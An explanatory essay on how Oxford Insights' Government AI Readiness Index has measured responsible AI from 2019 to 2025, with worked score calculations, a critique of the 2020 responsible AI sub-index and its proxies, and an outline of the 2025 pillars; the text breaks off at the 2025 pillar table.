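# How Oxford Insights measures responsible AI in its Government AI Readiness Index

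## What the index measures and how its scores are built

The Government AI Readiness Index ranks national governments by how well prepared they are to use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments on AI and digital technology, published the first edition in 2017 and the eighth in 2025. The 2017 edition covered only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019) extended the ranking to 194 governments. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, commissioned that edition and backed the 2020 one. *USA tops AI readiness index* (Global Government Forum, 2020) named IDRC and Oxford Insights as the compilers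 of the 2020 edition.

The ranking mainly measures capacity. Since 2020 Oxford Insights has also tried to score responsibility, first in a separate pilot ranking of 34 countries, then inside the main score, and since 2025 through pillars called Governance and Resilience. The meaning of these scores depends a good deal on how Oxford Insights calculates them and how much they count towards the total.

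### The question behind the ranking

In 2017 Oxford Insights asked how well placed governments were to benefit from AI in their operations and services. By 2019 it was asking how ready a given government is to implement AI in delivering public services to its citizens, which Miller and Stirling called their "exam question". *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) introduced a rebuilt method but kept the question. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) still described the question as "unchanged", and it remained in use through the 2024 edition.

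The question treats government as a user of AI. It does not cover whether a country's AI companies build dangerous systems, or whether its regulators could stop them. Miller and Stirling reasoned that governments need to implement AI "in a way that builds trust and legitimacy", and that this ideally requires legal and ethical frameworks. On that reasoning, good governance belongs in the index because it helps adoption. Someone who cares about preventing harm for its own sake might want many of the same laws, but would probably choose different things to measure.

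In 2019, Miller and Stirling used 11 metrics in four clusters. Two were in governance, a cluster added since 2017. One recorded whether the country had a data protection or privacy law (yes or no), and the other whether it had a national AI strategy (yes, no or pending). The other nine metrics covered infrastructure and data, skills and education, and government and public services. They included the number of AI start-ups, the quality of online public services and the general effectiveness of government. None of the 11 dealt directly with the ethics of AI, although the hypothesis behind the governance cluster mentioned ethical frameworks. The strategy metric had to serve as a proxy for the strength of a country's AI governance in general.

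Miller and Stirling rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and added up the results, so the maximum score was 11. Singapore came first with 9.186. Every metric had the same weight, so the yes-or-no metric on data protection law accounted for about 9% of the available points.

### From raw data to a score

Since 2020, Oxford Insights has scored governments on a scale of 0 to 100 and grouped its measures into more layers than in earlier editions. The 2020 edition had 33 indicators, each a single measured item. These fed into 10 dimensions, which fed into three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. Later editions kept this structure but added indicators. There were 39 in 2022 and 2023, and *Data Critique*, a web page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the number as 40 for 2024.

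An index of this kind is called a composite index, because it combines measurements that have no common unit. A count of start-ups, a survey answer from business executives and the presence of a law cannot go into one average as they stand. The method therefore begins by putting everything on one scale. Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues (2022), in *Government AI Readiness Index 2022*, give the formula, which on a scale of 100 is:

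score = 100 × (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here x is the country's raw value. The minimum was zero for every indicator except government effectiveness, where it was −2.5. The maximum was the highest possible value or, for indicators without one, the highest value any country had reached. In the second case, a country's score can fall even if its raw value stays the same, because the highest value has risen.

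Rogerson and colleagues set their own ceilings for two indicators. They capped mobile phone subscriptions at 130 per 100 people because they judged that more phones than that bring no further improvement. A country with 65 subscriptions per 100 people therefore scores 50, and countries with 130 and 180 both score 100. They capped the share of science and technology graduates who are women at 50%. For several skewed indicators, such as the number of technology companies worth over a billion dollars, they took logarithms before scoring so that a few countries with very high values would not push the other countries' scores close to zero.

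The index has changed how it handles missing data. In 2019 a missing value added nothing to a country's total. By 2022 Rogerson and colleagues were excluding countries that lacked data for half or more of the indicators, and filling most of the remaining gaps with the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. This penalises poorer countries less for their patchier data, but part of a country's score may now be based on other countries' data. Rogerson and colleagues acknowledge that several small Pacific states, only just above the cutoff, have scores "fairly reliant on imputed data".

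Each dimension's score is then the mean of its indicators, each pillar's score is the mean of its dimensions, and the total score is the mean of the three pillars. The table lists the ten dimensions as the 2022 edition names them, with the share of the total that this averaging gives each one.

| Pillar | Dimension | What it covers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Vision | A national AI strategy | 1/12 |
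| Government | Governance and Ethics | Regulation and ethical frameworks | 1/12 |
| Government | Digital Capacity | Existing digital capacity inside government | 1/12 |
| Government | Adaptability | Ability to change and innovate | 1/12 |
| Technology Sector | Maturity | Ability of firms to supply government | 1/9 |
| Technology Sector | Innovation Capacity | Conditions for innovation | 1/9 |
| Technology Sector | Human Capital | Skills in the population | 1/9 |
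| Data and Infrastructure | Infrastructure | Networks, cloud computing and similar | 1/9 |
| Data and Infrastructure | Data Availability | Data that could train AI models | 1/9 |
| Data and Infrastructure | Data Representativeness | Whether the data reflect the whole population | 1/9 |

The index gives items equal weight within each group but not across the whole index, although Rogerson and colleagues write that all indicators, dimensions and pillars had equal weight. The Government pillar has four dimensions and the other two pillars have three each, so each Government dimension counts for less. The weights of single indicators differ more. In 2022, Vision contained only one indicator, the existence of a national AI strategy, which was worth 8.33 points out of 100. Governance and Ethics contained five, worth 1.67 points each. Data Representativeness contained two, worth 5.56 points each.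 One of them, the cost of an internet-enabled device relative to income, counted for more than three times as much as any single measure of governance or ethics. These differences follow from how many items each group contains and need not have been intended.

### The United Kingdom's score in 2020

The United Kingdom came second in 2020, behind the United States, and its published scores allow a check of the whole calculation. In the Government pillar it received 100 for Vision, 89.48 for Governance and Ethics, 75.95 for Digital Capacity and 67.59 for Adaptability:

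(100 + 89.48 + 75.95 + 67.59) / 4 = 83.25

Its Technology Sector score was 65.64. The three dimensions of Data and Infrastructure stood at 93.38, 98.70 and 91.36:

(93.38 + 98.70 + 91.36) / 3 = 94.48

The text of the 2020 edition prints this last figure as 93.48. That is almost certainly a misprint, because only 94.48 yields the published total:

(83.25 + 65.64 + 94.48) / 3 = 81.12

With 93.48 the total would have been 80.79.

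The governance-and-ethics dimension makes up a quarter of one pillar, and that pillar makes up a third of the total, so the dimension's share is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. This is slightly less than the one eleventh that a single question about a data protection law had carried a year earlier. The United Kingdom's score of 89.48 in the dimension contributed about 7.5 points to its total of 81.12. Had the country scored zero on every law, regulation and ethical principle in the dimension but kept its other scores, its total would still have been about 73.7.

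Governance and ethics makes up only a twelfth of the total score, but it can still change a country's rank where scores are close. In 2022 the Netherlands ranked tenth with 75.11 and France seventh with 75.78. Ten more points on governance and ethics would have added 0.83 to the Dutch total and put the Netherlands ahead of France. The gaps were wider at the top, where second-placed Singapore would have needed about 19 more points in the dimension to catch the United States.

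Averaging also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. In 2022, Singapore scored higher than the United States on Government (89.68 to 86.21) and Data and Infrastructure (94.17 to 89.28), but ranked below it overall because Singapore's technology sector scored 68.50 and the American one 81.67. Similarly, a government with weak safeguards can offset them with good broadband and a large software industry. The 2022 method has no rule to prevent this, such as a minimum governance score for a high ranking.

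### Readiness and use

Readiness means having the conditions for using AI. A government can have these conditions and not use AI, or use it even though several are missing. None of the 39 indicators in the 2022 edition counts the AI systems a government runs.

Miller and Stirling ranked China 20th in 2019 but said they did not believe the result. Chinese authorities already used AI widely in public services, and they would have expected the country to rank at or very near the top. They attributed the low rank at least partly to missing data, since China did not appear in the Open Data Index, the source for one of the 11 metrics. Even a perfect mark on that metric would have raised China's score by only one point, from 7.370 to 8.370, which would have placed it 11th, between Japan and Australia.

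China ranked 19th in the 2020 index, which used a new method and three times as many indicators. Oxford Insights had treated an almost identical earlier rank as a data problem, but this time it defended the ranking. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* reports that Oxford Insights attributed China's position to the difference between readiness and implementation, and described the country as "making better use of its capabilities than many other countries" with higher readiness scores.

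The later explanation is the better one, I think most readers would agree, at least as an account of what the index is for.

If a government can be among the world's most active users of AI and still rank 19th, readers can learn little from the ranking about what governments do with AI, and nothing about whether they do it well.

### Why responsible use came in

In 2019, Miller and Stirling were already warning that AI in public services, without due care for ethics and safety, could be "at best ineffective, and at worst, very dangerous". They also saw a risk that their ranking might encourage governments to race one another, which they wrote was not its purpose. Yet a government earned almost no credit for taking care under their 11 metrics. A country could rise in the ranking by training more programmers or putting more services online, regardless of how it then used the technology.

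Shearer and colleagues responded in 2020 with the responsible AI sub-index, a pilot ranking separate from the main one. The United States ranked first for readiness but 24th of 34 countries for responsible use.

A ranking of responsible use needs some account of what responsibility is, and the sub-index borrowed its account, loosely, from the OECD AI Principles. Forty-two countries agreed to these in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five values-based principles, addressed to everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

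- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, which includes reducing inequality.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, among them privacy and non-discrimination.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it affects adversely should be able to challenge the outcome.
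- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing unreasonable safety risks.
- Accountability: those who build and run AI systems should answer for how they work.

The OECD revised the wording in 2024, and the heading of the second principle now names privacy explicitly.

The same document also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape a supportive policy environment, build human skills, and cooperate internationally. Most of these are close to what the readiness index already measured. The values-based principles are much harder to quantify. No statistical office publishes a yearly figure for how fairly a country's public bodies use algorithms, as it can for graduates or broadband connections, so ranking 34 countries on fairness requires a proxy.

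## The 2020 responsible AI sub-index

Shearer and colleagues knew that proxies would be a problem. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023), that many of the values behind responsible use are hard to quantify and that global data on them are scarce. They still created the sub-index, but on a small scale.

### Countries, dimensions and data

The pilot covered 34 countries: the top 20 in the 2020 readiness index, plus 14 others that Shearer and colleagues featured in their report. China qualified by ranking 19th. Senegal was almost certainly included as a featured country, since Sub-Saharan Africa was among the lowest-scoring regions for readiness.

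The 2020 sub-index used nine indicators to measure four dimensions: inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy. Inclusivity concerns whether AI serves the whole population or leaves some groups worse off. Accountability concerns whether anyone answers for what an AI system does, and transparency concerns whether people can find out how it is used. All four dimensions have a basis in the OECD AI Principles, but the principle on robustness, security and safety has no dimension of its own.

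The nine indicators shared 100 points, or about 11 each on average, so a single source could change a country's score substantially. Shearer and colleagues mention five measures when discussing the results. The table shows what each one records and the risk or quality it can be a proxy for.

| Measure | What it records | What it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Political Engagement Index (Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation) | How openly large companies handle lobbying, political donations and other contacts with politics | The risk that technology companies shape AI policy out of public view |
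| Number of surveillance companies | Surveillance firms with headquarters in the country | The risk of intrusive monitoring |
| Freedom on the Net (Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group) | Access to the internet, limits on content and violations of users' rights | Respect for privacy and free expression online |
| Automation Readiness Index (Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company) | Policies on innovation, education and labour markets that prepare a country for automation | Protection for workers whose jobs AI may change |
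| Inequality | How unevenly a country's income is spread | The risk that AI excludes people |

None of the five records an AI system that a government runs. Freedom on the Net comes closest, because it covers how governments treat people online, but a country can score badly on it by blocking websites or jailing bloggers, with no AI involved. The other four describe companies, the labour market or society at large.

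Inequality can be a sensible measure of responsible AI, even though it is indirect. The OECD principles ask that AI help to reduce inequality, and a very unequal country has more people whom a badly designed system could shut out. But inequality depends mostly on wages, taxes and benefits. A country's inequality figure could stay the same whether its government checked every algorithm for bias before using it or bought untested software for its welfare offices.

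The Automation Readiness Index is itself a readiness ranking, and it scores countries on some of the same things as the main index, such as education and support for innovation. Countries may do well on it because they protect their workers, or simply because they are rich and well organised.

Erkkilä, a social scientist at the University of Helsinki, finds the same weakness across the new AI rankings, which treat ethics narrowly or through proxies that have little to do with AI. Erkkilä counted only three AI-specific indicators among the 42 then in the main readiness index: the existence of a national AI strategy, the number of AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars) and the number of AI research papers. The reason, according to Erkkilä, is that organisations that want to cover many countries with limited resources have to use existing data, most of which come from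 older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and digital government.

### The results

Estonia came first with 79.9, followed by Norway with 77.2 and Luxembourg with 76.5. Senegal was ninth. The United Kingdom came 22nd with 54.6 and the United States 24th with 50.0. Russia was 33rd, and China came last with 34.5.

The order of the top three means little. Estonia and Luxembourg were 3.4 points apart, less than a third of the points an average indicator could contribute, so a modest revision to one source could have reversed their order. A modest revision could also have reversed the order of the United Kingdom and the United States, which were 4.6 points apart.

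Russia and China rank at the bottom, as most readers would expect, but this is only weak evidence that the sub-index works. Almost any ranking of political freedom would put both countries near the bottom of this group, whatever their governments did with AI.

The scores of the democracies are a harder test of the sub-index. The American score is 15.5 points above China's and 29.9 points below Estonia's, which puts the United States almost twice as far from Estonia as from China. This result is much less remarkable if the scores describe a mix of internet freedom, inequality and the conduct of companies than if they describe how governments use AI.

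### Explaining the British and American scores

Shearer and colleagues gave several reasons for the low British and American scores. Both countries have large technology sectors, and a number of their companies score poorly on the Corporate Political Engagement Index. Shearer and colleagues concluded from this that there is "a risk of regulatory capture" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and US marked down on responsible AI*), meaning that public rules could come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. They also pointed to the two countries' surveillance industries and to inequality.

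These reasons explain the scores only arithmetically. The sub-index counts lobbying transparency, surveillance companies and inequality, so a country that does badly on them gets a low score by construction. Showing that capture had occurred would require evidence that AI policy was shaped to suit companies' interests, such as a rule that ministers dropped after lobbying. Companies' secrecy about their political activity makes capture more likely, but it is not evidence that capture happened.

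Shearer and colleagues admit that counting surveillance companies by headquarters over-represents the West. A British firm that sells phone-tracking software to a foreign ministry counts against the United Kingdom, while the government that uses the software on its own citizens loses nothing on this measure. The count also omits surveillance tools that states develop inside their own security services. Large economies tend to have more companies of every kind, so a count that isn't adjusted for size favours Luxembourg over the United States.

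Correcting this bias in the surveillance count would not have closed the gap between the United States and Estonia. If the United States scored zero on surveillance companies and the indicator had the average weight, full marks would have raised its score from 50.0 to 61.1. That would have put it above the United Kingdom, assuming the British score stayed the same, but still more than 15 points below Luxembourg. The gap to Estonia is nearly as large as full marks on three average indicators, so the United States must have done worse than Estonia on several measures.

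For the United Kingdom, Shearer and colleagues also cited the A-level grading algorithm. A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The algorithm took account of each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a grade. Ministers abandoned the adjusted grades within days, after protests.

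This is by far the best evidence in the discussion, because a public body applied an algorithm to citizens and caused harm that people could document. But the five measures in the table could not capture it, since none of them would have changed if the regulator had tested its algorithm properly or had never built one. They also could not capture Computer Weekly's own example, the criticism of the London police over their trial of facial recognition.

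### Readiness for responsible use, or responsible use

Shearer and colleagues sometimes describe the sub-index as measuring how ready countries are to use AI responsibly, and sometimes as measuring how responsibly they use it. They had relied on this distinction between readiness and use to defend China's rank in the main index. Under the first description, a low score would mean that safeguards or social conditions are weak, while under the second it would mean that a government is doing something wrong with AI now.

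Richard Stirling, the chief executive of Oxford Insights and one of the report's three authors, interpreted the scores in the second sense. He told Computer Weekly that some of the leading AI nations were not prioritising responsible AI enough or practising it as they should. The indicators can hardly support the claim about practice. Stirling also named the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Israel as countries that needed to make AI benefit all their citizens.

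Senegal finished ninth, 13 places above the United Kingdom, but a government with few AI systems has few chances to use them irresponsibly, and it gets no credit on these measures for using them well. Such a country is also unlikely to have a large surveillance industry or technology giants that lobby in secret. Senegal's rank may reflect strengths in its laws and institutions, the absence of the industries that pulled the British and American scores down, or both. The total score cannot separate these explanations.

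The sub-index is easier to defend as a measure of background conditions for responsible AI use. Internet freedom, open lobbying and a fairly equal society are plausible conditions of this kind, and a government that lacks them has more to guard against. On this reading, the American score of 50.0 points to risks in the setting where American agencies adopt AI, but does not show what those agencies do.

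### A rank among 34

The selection of countries also limits the ranking. The United States placed 24th in a group of 34 that leaned heavily towards governments with high readiness scores. The 2021 edition of the main index ranked 160 countries. If the responsibility ranking had covered that many, the same American score could have placed the United States anywhere from 24th to 150th, depending on how the 126 missing countries did. Many of them probably have weaker privacy laws and less internet freedom than the United States, which would put it closer to 24th, but the pilot has no data on them.

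A high readiness score does not guarantee a high responsibility score. The two countries that led the main ranking came 24th and 22nd in the pilot. But the pilot cannot show whether readiness and responsibility generally diverge, because any pattern among its 34 countries may come from the way they were chosen. Twenty were included because they scored well on readiness, and the rest because they were of interest to the people writing the report.

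### Reception

Journalists could write opposite headlines from the same publication. Global Government Forum announced that the United States had topped the readiness index and mentioned beneath the photograph that it ranked 24th for responsible use. Computer Weekly led with the responsibility scores and presented the United Kingdom and the United States as having lost marks.

Computer Weekly's account also shows how easily readers miss the distinctions behind the scores. It reported that the United Kingdom had led the world in "government use of AI" in 2019, but Singapore came first that year, and the index ranked readiness, not use. The article made the same mistake when it described the 2020 ranks of the United States and the United Kingdom as ranks for use of AI and investment in it. It also said the researchers had found that Finland and Estonia "must" focus more on privacy legislation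 and ethics frameworks. This advice is odd because the article had just reported the region's high scores, and the researchers may well have meant that these countries already do so.

The gap between the two rankings also attracted academic interest. In *Ready but irresponsible?*, Nzobonimpa and Savard (2023) used Oxford Insights' data to study why readiness does not always come with accountability, even in some of the most advanced democracies. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. The researcher first gives each country a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in sets such as "countries with high readiness". A country might be 0.9 in that set and 0.4 in the set of accountable countries. The researcher then checks which combinations of memberships reliably occur with the outcome. Unlike an average, this method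 allows for a condition that matters only when another is present, and for countries that reach the same outcome through different combinations of conditions.

Nzobonimpa and Savard concluded that advancement in AI is not enough, and that privacy, transparency, inclusion and accountability are key to responsible government use. These are also the sub-index's four dimensions, under almost the same names. The conclusion is a reasonable description of what responsibility involves, but it does little to validate the sub-index, because their analysis uses Oxford Insights' scores and so shares any weaknesses in the proxies.

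### What became of the pilot

Oxford Insights left the sub-index out of its 2021 edition and said it would publish it again in 2022 as a "standalone project". Erkkilä calls the omission problematic because the United States and the United Kingdom had ranked poorly and including the responsibility scores could have changed the main ranking significantly.

The British figures for 2020 give an idea of the size of the effect. If the sub-index had become a fourth pillar with the same weight as the others, the United Kingdom's total would have fallen from 81.12 to 74.49:

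(3 × 81.12 + 54.6) / 4 = 74.49

As a fifth dimension inside the Government pillar, it would have had much less effect, leaving the total at about 79.2. So Erkkilä is right if responsibility had counted as a pillar, but the case is weaker if it had counted as a dimension. Either way, Oxford Insights would first have had to find data for well over a hundred more countries, and it ran a small pilot because such data was hard to find.

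The promised edition does not seem to have appeared. Rogerson and colleagues published the main index in December 2022 with the usual three pillars but no sub-index. In the foreword, Stirling still called for new regulation and warned that AI systems could "entrench old inequalities". IDRC, which had backed the 2020 edition, later co-funded a different project, the Global Index on Responsible AI.

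That year, Rogerson and colleagues added the share of science and technology graduates who are women to the main index, an indicator close to the pilot's inclusivity dimension. They reasoned that a more diverse group of developers is more likely to build AI that meets the needs of the whole population, and suggested that otherwise advanced countries with low scores on this indicator "may not be advancing inclusively". Western Europe and the Pacific had the lowest regional averages. Two years earlier, Norway and Luxembourg had been among the three most responsible countries in the pilot, which used different proxies.

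## Ethics inside the main score, 2020 to 2024

Oxford Insights also scored ethics in the main index, whose Government pillar included a governance-and-ethics dimension from 2020 to 2024. This dimension continued after the pilot sub-index ended, until the six pillars of the 2025 edition replaced it. It covered far more countries than the pilot, reaching 193 by 2023. It also measured rather different things, and some countries that did badly on one measure did well on the other.

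### The five indicators

Rogerson and colleagues used five indicators for the dimension in 2022, and Hankins and colleagues replaced one of them a year later.

| Indicator | Source | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy legislation | A United Nations list of national laws | Having a law |
| Cybersecurity | Global Cybersecurity Index (International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency) | National commitments to cybersecurity |
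| Legal framework's adaptability to digital business models (2022 edition) | World Economic Forum survey of business leaders | Laws that keep up with digital firms |
| Regulatory quality (2023 edition, in place of the previous row) | Worldwide Governance Indicators (World Bank) | Rules that help private business |
| National ethics framework | Desk research | Having a framework |
| Accountability | Worldwide Governance Indicators | Citizens' say in government and a free press |

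Only the ethics framework is specifically about AI. The Worldwide Governance Indicators combine surveys and expert assessments of how well countries are governed, and their accountability score mostly reflects political freedom. That score has little in common with the pilot's accountability dimension except the name.

For the ethics framework, Oxford Insights looked for documents itself, using collections such as AI Ethics Lab's, and the annexes label the result yes or no. The other indicators come from other organisations' data, which Oxford Insights converts to its scale of 0 to 100. The governance indicators run from about −2.5 to 2.5, so in 2023 Hankins and colleagues set their minimum at −2.5. If the maximum is 2.5, a country with −1.5 on accountability, a typical value for an authoritarian state, scores 20:

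100 × (−1.5 + 2.5) / (2.5 + 2.5) = 20

A country with 1.5, a typical value for an established democracy, scores 80.

Hankins and colleagues replaced the earlier indicator in 2023 because the World Economic Forum had not updated the indicator's source since 2019, though the 2023 edition still used cybersecurity data from 2020. The earlier indicator dealt with digital law, whereas the new one records perceptions of a government's ability to make rules that "permit and promote private sector development". A government could therefore raise its score by cutting paperwork for businesses unrelated to AI, such as restaurants, and a strict law on AI might lower it.

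A low score on the governance and ethics dimension can have several causes, so it does not by itself show that a country needs more legislation. Singapore was strong elsewhere in the Government pillar but ranked lower on this dimension, and Rogerson and colleagues suggested that it needed more legislative work to protect citizens from the harms of public sector innovation. That may be good advice, but Singapore has had a general data protection law since 2012, and its limits on political freedom would lower its accountability score however well it regulated AI.

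### What an ethics framework is worth

A national ethics framework is one of five equally weighted indicators in a dimension that makes up one twelfth of the total score, so it is worth one sixtieth of the total, or about 1.67 points out of 100. A data protection law is worth the same, down from one eleventh of the total in 2019. Accountability also has a weight of one sixtieth, so the 60-point difference on that indicator between the authoritarian state and the democracy above becomes a one-point difference in the final score.

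A national AI strategy counts five times as much toward a country's score as an ethics framework. New Zealand, which Hankins and colleagues describe as having neither document, came 49th in 2023 with 60.18 points. If it scored zero for both, publishing an ethics framework would have lifted it to 42nd place, and publishing a strategy would have lifted it to 25th.

Senegal published an AI strategy in 2023, and its score for the Government pillar rose from 35.01 to 59.65. Going from no strategy to full marks for one adds 25 points to that pillar, so the strategy can account for the whole rise. Senegal climbed from 116th to 91st, though its scores for the other two pillars barely changed.

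Governments seem to have earned points just for announcing a strategy. The annexes label the indicator yes or no, but also mention that a few unnamed indicators can only take the values 0, 50 and 100. Ethiopia and Sri Lanka had not yet released their forthcoming strategies in 2023, but their Government scores rose by 12.14 and 11.86 points, close to the 12.5 that half marks for a strategy would add. Tajikistan, which announced a strategy in 2022 and published it in 2023, gained a similar 11.37 points. If this reading is right, an announcement added 4.17 points to the total score, two and a half times as much as a finished ethics framework.

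Few countries had an ethics framework at the time. Rogerson and colleagues classed the indicator as skewed, meaning that nearly all countries had the same value. They did not publish a count, but a pure yes-or-no indicator meets their test only if no more than about 15% of countries have the less common value. That means at most about 26 of the 181 ranked countries had a framework. The indicator was no longer classed as skewed in 2023, which suggests that more governments had a framework by then.

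### Internet access as a proxy for biased data

The index also addressed fairness in its Data and Infrastructure pillar. An AI system trained on little data about a group of people tends to make more mistakes about them. The data representativeness dimension was meant to capture this risk, and it carried a third more weight than all five governance-and-ethics indicators combined.

It has two indicators. The first is the gap between men's and women's internet access, from the Economist Intelligence Unit's Inclusive Internet Index. Oxford Insights subtracts the gap from 100, so a country with a gap of 30 scores 70. The second is the cost of an internet-enabled device relative to income per head, from the Mobile Connectivity Index of GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators. *Data Critique* lists the same two sources for the 2024 edition. Closing a gender gap of 30 adds 1.67 points to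 a country's total score, the same amount as having an ethics framework.

The reasoning is that people who are offline leave few digital traces, so a system trained on those traces will represent them poorly. This is plausible for data from phones and websites. But much of the data governments hold does not depend on internet access, such as tax, school and hospital records, and it can lead to unfair results even when it covers everyone. The A-level algorithm, for example, was unfair for reasons other than gaps in the data. The United Kingdom scored above 90 on data representativeness in 2020.

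Hankins and colleagues describe another way data can fail to represent a population. A government without a strong local technology sector may have to buy AI from abroad, and that AI may have been trained on foreign data that do not fit the country. Neither indicator measures this. A country where every adult has a cheap smartphone would score very well even if its welfare system used software trained on data about Americans.

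### Two scores from the same report

In 2020 some countries received both a governance-and-ethics score and a responsible AI sub-index score. The table compares the two for five countries that Shearer and colleagues profiled.

| Country | Governance and ethics | Responsible AI sub-index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 89.5 | 54.6 | −34.9 |
| Estonia | 64.9 | 79.9 | +15.0 |
| Germany | 63.0 | 59.7 | −3.3 |
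| Russia | 57.9 | 39.1 | −18.8 |
| Portugal | 55.4 | 72.4 | +17.0 |

The two orders have nothing to do with each other. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, is

1 − 6 × (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / (5 × 24) = 0

where the numbers in the first bracket are the squared differences between each country's two ranks. Five countries are far too few to establish a general pattern, though. Without the United Kingdom the correlation would be 0.4, and without Russia it would be −0.4. The table shows that the two measures can disagree badly about particular countries, and it leaves open how often they do.

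The British gap is the easiest to explain. The United Kingdom's privacy law, strong cybersecurity and many official publications on AI ethics count in the dimension, but its surveillance companies, inequality and corporate secrecy about lobbying count only in the sub-index.

Estonia may have trailed the United Kingdom largely because it lacked an ethics framework. If the 2020 dimension had the same five indicators as the 2022 one, a country without a framework could score at most 80, so the United Kingdom, which scored higher, must have received credit for one. A missing framework would account for 20 of the 24.6 points between the two countries. It would also explain why Computer Weekly reported that Estonia "must" focus more on ethics frameworks.

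The scores for Russia and Portugal are the hardest to reconcile. Russia scored 2.5 points more than Portugal for governance and ethics, but 33.3 points less for responsible use. A government that censors the internet can still have a data protection law and good cyber defences, and censorship would substantially lower only one of the five governance and ethics indicators, accountability. The sub-index includes Freedom on the Net, which measures censorship directly. Despite its faults, the sub-index is the better guide here to where citizens are safer from state abuse of AI.

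### What a document does not show

The most serious objection to the dimension is that documents earn the same credit whether or not anyone follows them. A data protection law counts even if the regulator has no staff, and a non-binding ethics framework counts as much as one that binds every ministry.

Some of the strongest safeguards in the 2023 report appear in its regional chapters and hardly affect the scores. Canada requires most federal institutions that use AI to carry out and publish an assessment of its impact. In 2023 it extended the rule to systems used inside government and added a mandatory gender-based analysis. This is close to what one would hope for from a responsible government, but at best it could help Canada get a "yes" for having an ethics framework. In the United States, President Biden ordered every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Hankins and colleagues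 write that the American and Canadian scores for the Government pillar seem to reflect such initiatives, but the American score fell slightly that year, from 86.21 to 86.04.

New Zealand did even worse. Its score for the Government pillar fell from 63.23 to 51.85 in 2023, although its government published its first public AI policy documents that year, which were guidance on generative AI for public servants and for teachers. It probably lost the half marks it had received in 2022 for a strategy in preparation, because it still had no strategy a year later. New Zealand was then almost eight points behind Senegal in the pillar that is meant to reflect how well a government manages AI.

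Scores like these also give governments a reason to invest in whatever raises their rank. A minister who wants a better rank by next year can commission a strategy much faster than she can train inspectors, and training inspectors would add no points on the yes-or-no indicators. It is much harder to show that any government has acted on this incentive than to show that the incentive exists. Rwanda and Senegal wrote their strategies with the help of development organisations, and both had good reasons apart from the ranking to want one. The incentive is also weak for ethics frameworks, because each is worth only 1.67 points.

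Another criticism, which has some merit, is that global measures miss what African governments do. Seven southern African countries met in Namibia in 2022 and agreed on recommendations for AI governance across the region, but the index scores countries one at a time, so joint work does not directly raise their scores. Missing data add to the problem. Of the 26 countries whose 2023 scores relied on estimates for more than 40% of the data, nine are African. The estimates are based on data from countries in the same region and income group, so a government that has done better than its neighbours may get little credit for it.

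The order in which governments produce AI strategies and ethical guidelines also matters. Nearly every country has written its strategy first. Hankins and colleagues point out that this could change, because UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is helping about 50 countries, most of them developing ones, to put its recommendation on AI ethics into practice. Some of them may publish ethical guidelines before they have a strategy. A government that did so would gain 1.67 points, while one that announced a strategy would apparently gain 4.17.

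The method may overlook much African work on AI, but it does not always lower African scores. African governments were among those that gained most from the counting of documents. Rwanda, Senegal and Benin all scored higher than New Zealand on the Government pillar in 2023, and all three had just published strategies.

### The case for counting documents

Oxford Insights has a reasonable reply to much of this. The index measures whether governments are ready to use AI, and rules are a precondition for using it well. Rogerson and colleagues treat readiness as the foundation and using AI "effectively and responsibly" as a further step. They also want to rank as many countries as possible, so they choose indicators with data for most of them. Comparable data on practice do not exist for 193 countries.

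Whether a law exists can also matter a great deal, and a yes-or-no indicator is enough to show when one is missing. Rogerson and colleagues report that companies and charities in the fishing industry were already using AI to watch workers on vessels, while no Pacific island state had a general data protection law.

The reply works well for the data protection indicator but less well for the ethics framework. Oxford Insights was already researching the frameworks itself, and in 2022 there were probably no more than about 26 to read. It could have checked whether each one was binding, named an enforcement body, and covered the government's own systems, and then given partial credit. The scarcity of global data does not explain why a binding rule and a statement of good intentions earned the same 1.67 points.

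## The 2025 pillars and how much of AI safety they capture

Oxford Insights rebuilt the index for its eighth edition, which it published in December 2025 and corrected in January 2026. It dropped the question about public services that had guided the ranking since 2019 and now asks to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public".

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the edition, give three reasons for the change. First, public services are only one way for people to benefit from AI. Second, the benefits are not inevitable, so a government also has to limit the harm AI does to individuals and society. Third, governments want advice from the index on their whole response to AI. The second reason matters most for safety. Under the old question, good governance counted because it helped adoption, whereas the new question makes preventing harm part of the index's purpose.

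### Six pillars and their weights

The 2025 edition ranks 195 countries. It has 69 indicators, up from 40 a year earlier, in 14 dimensions and six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A national vision for AI, with resources and international cooperation behind it | 10% |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, networks and data | 25% |
| Governance | Principles for AI, the government's own practices, and help with complying with rules | 15% |
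| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and expanding AI in government, and online services | 15% |
| Development and Diffusion | AI companies, skills, research and business use | 25% |
| Resilience | Handling AI's social, economic and environmental effects, and watching for new risks to national safety and security | 10% |

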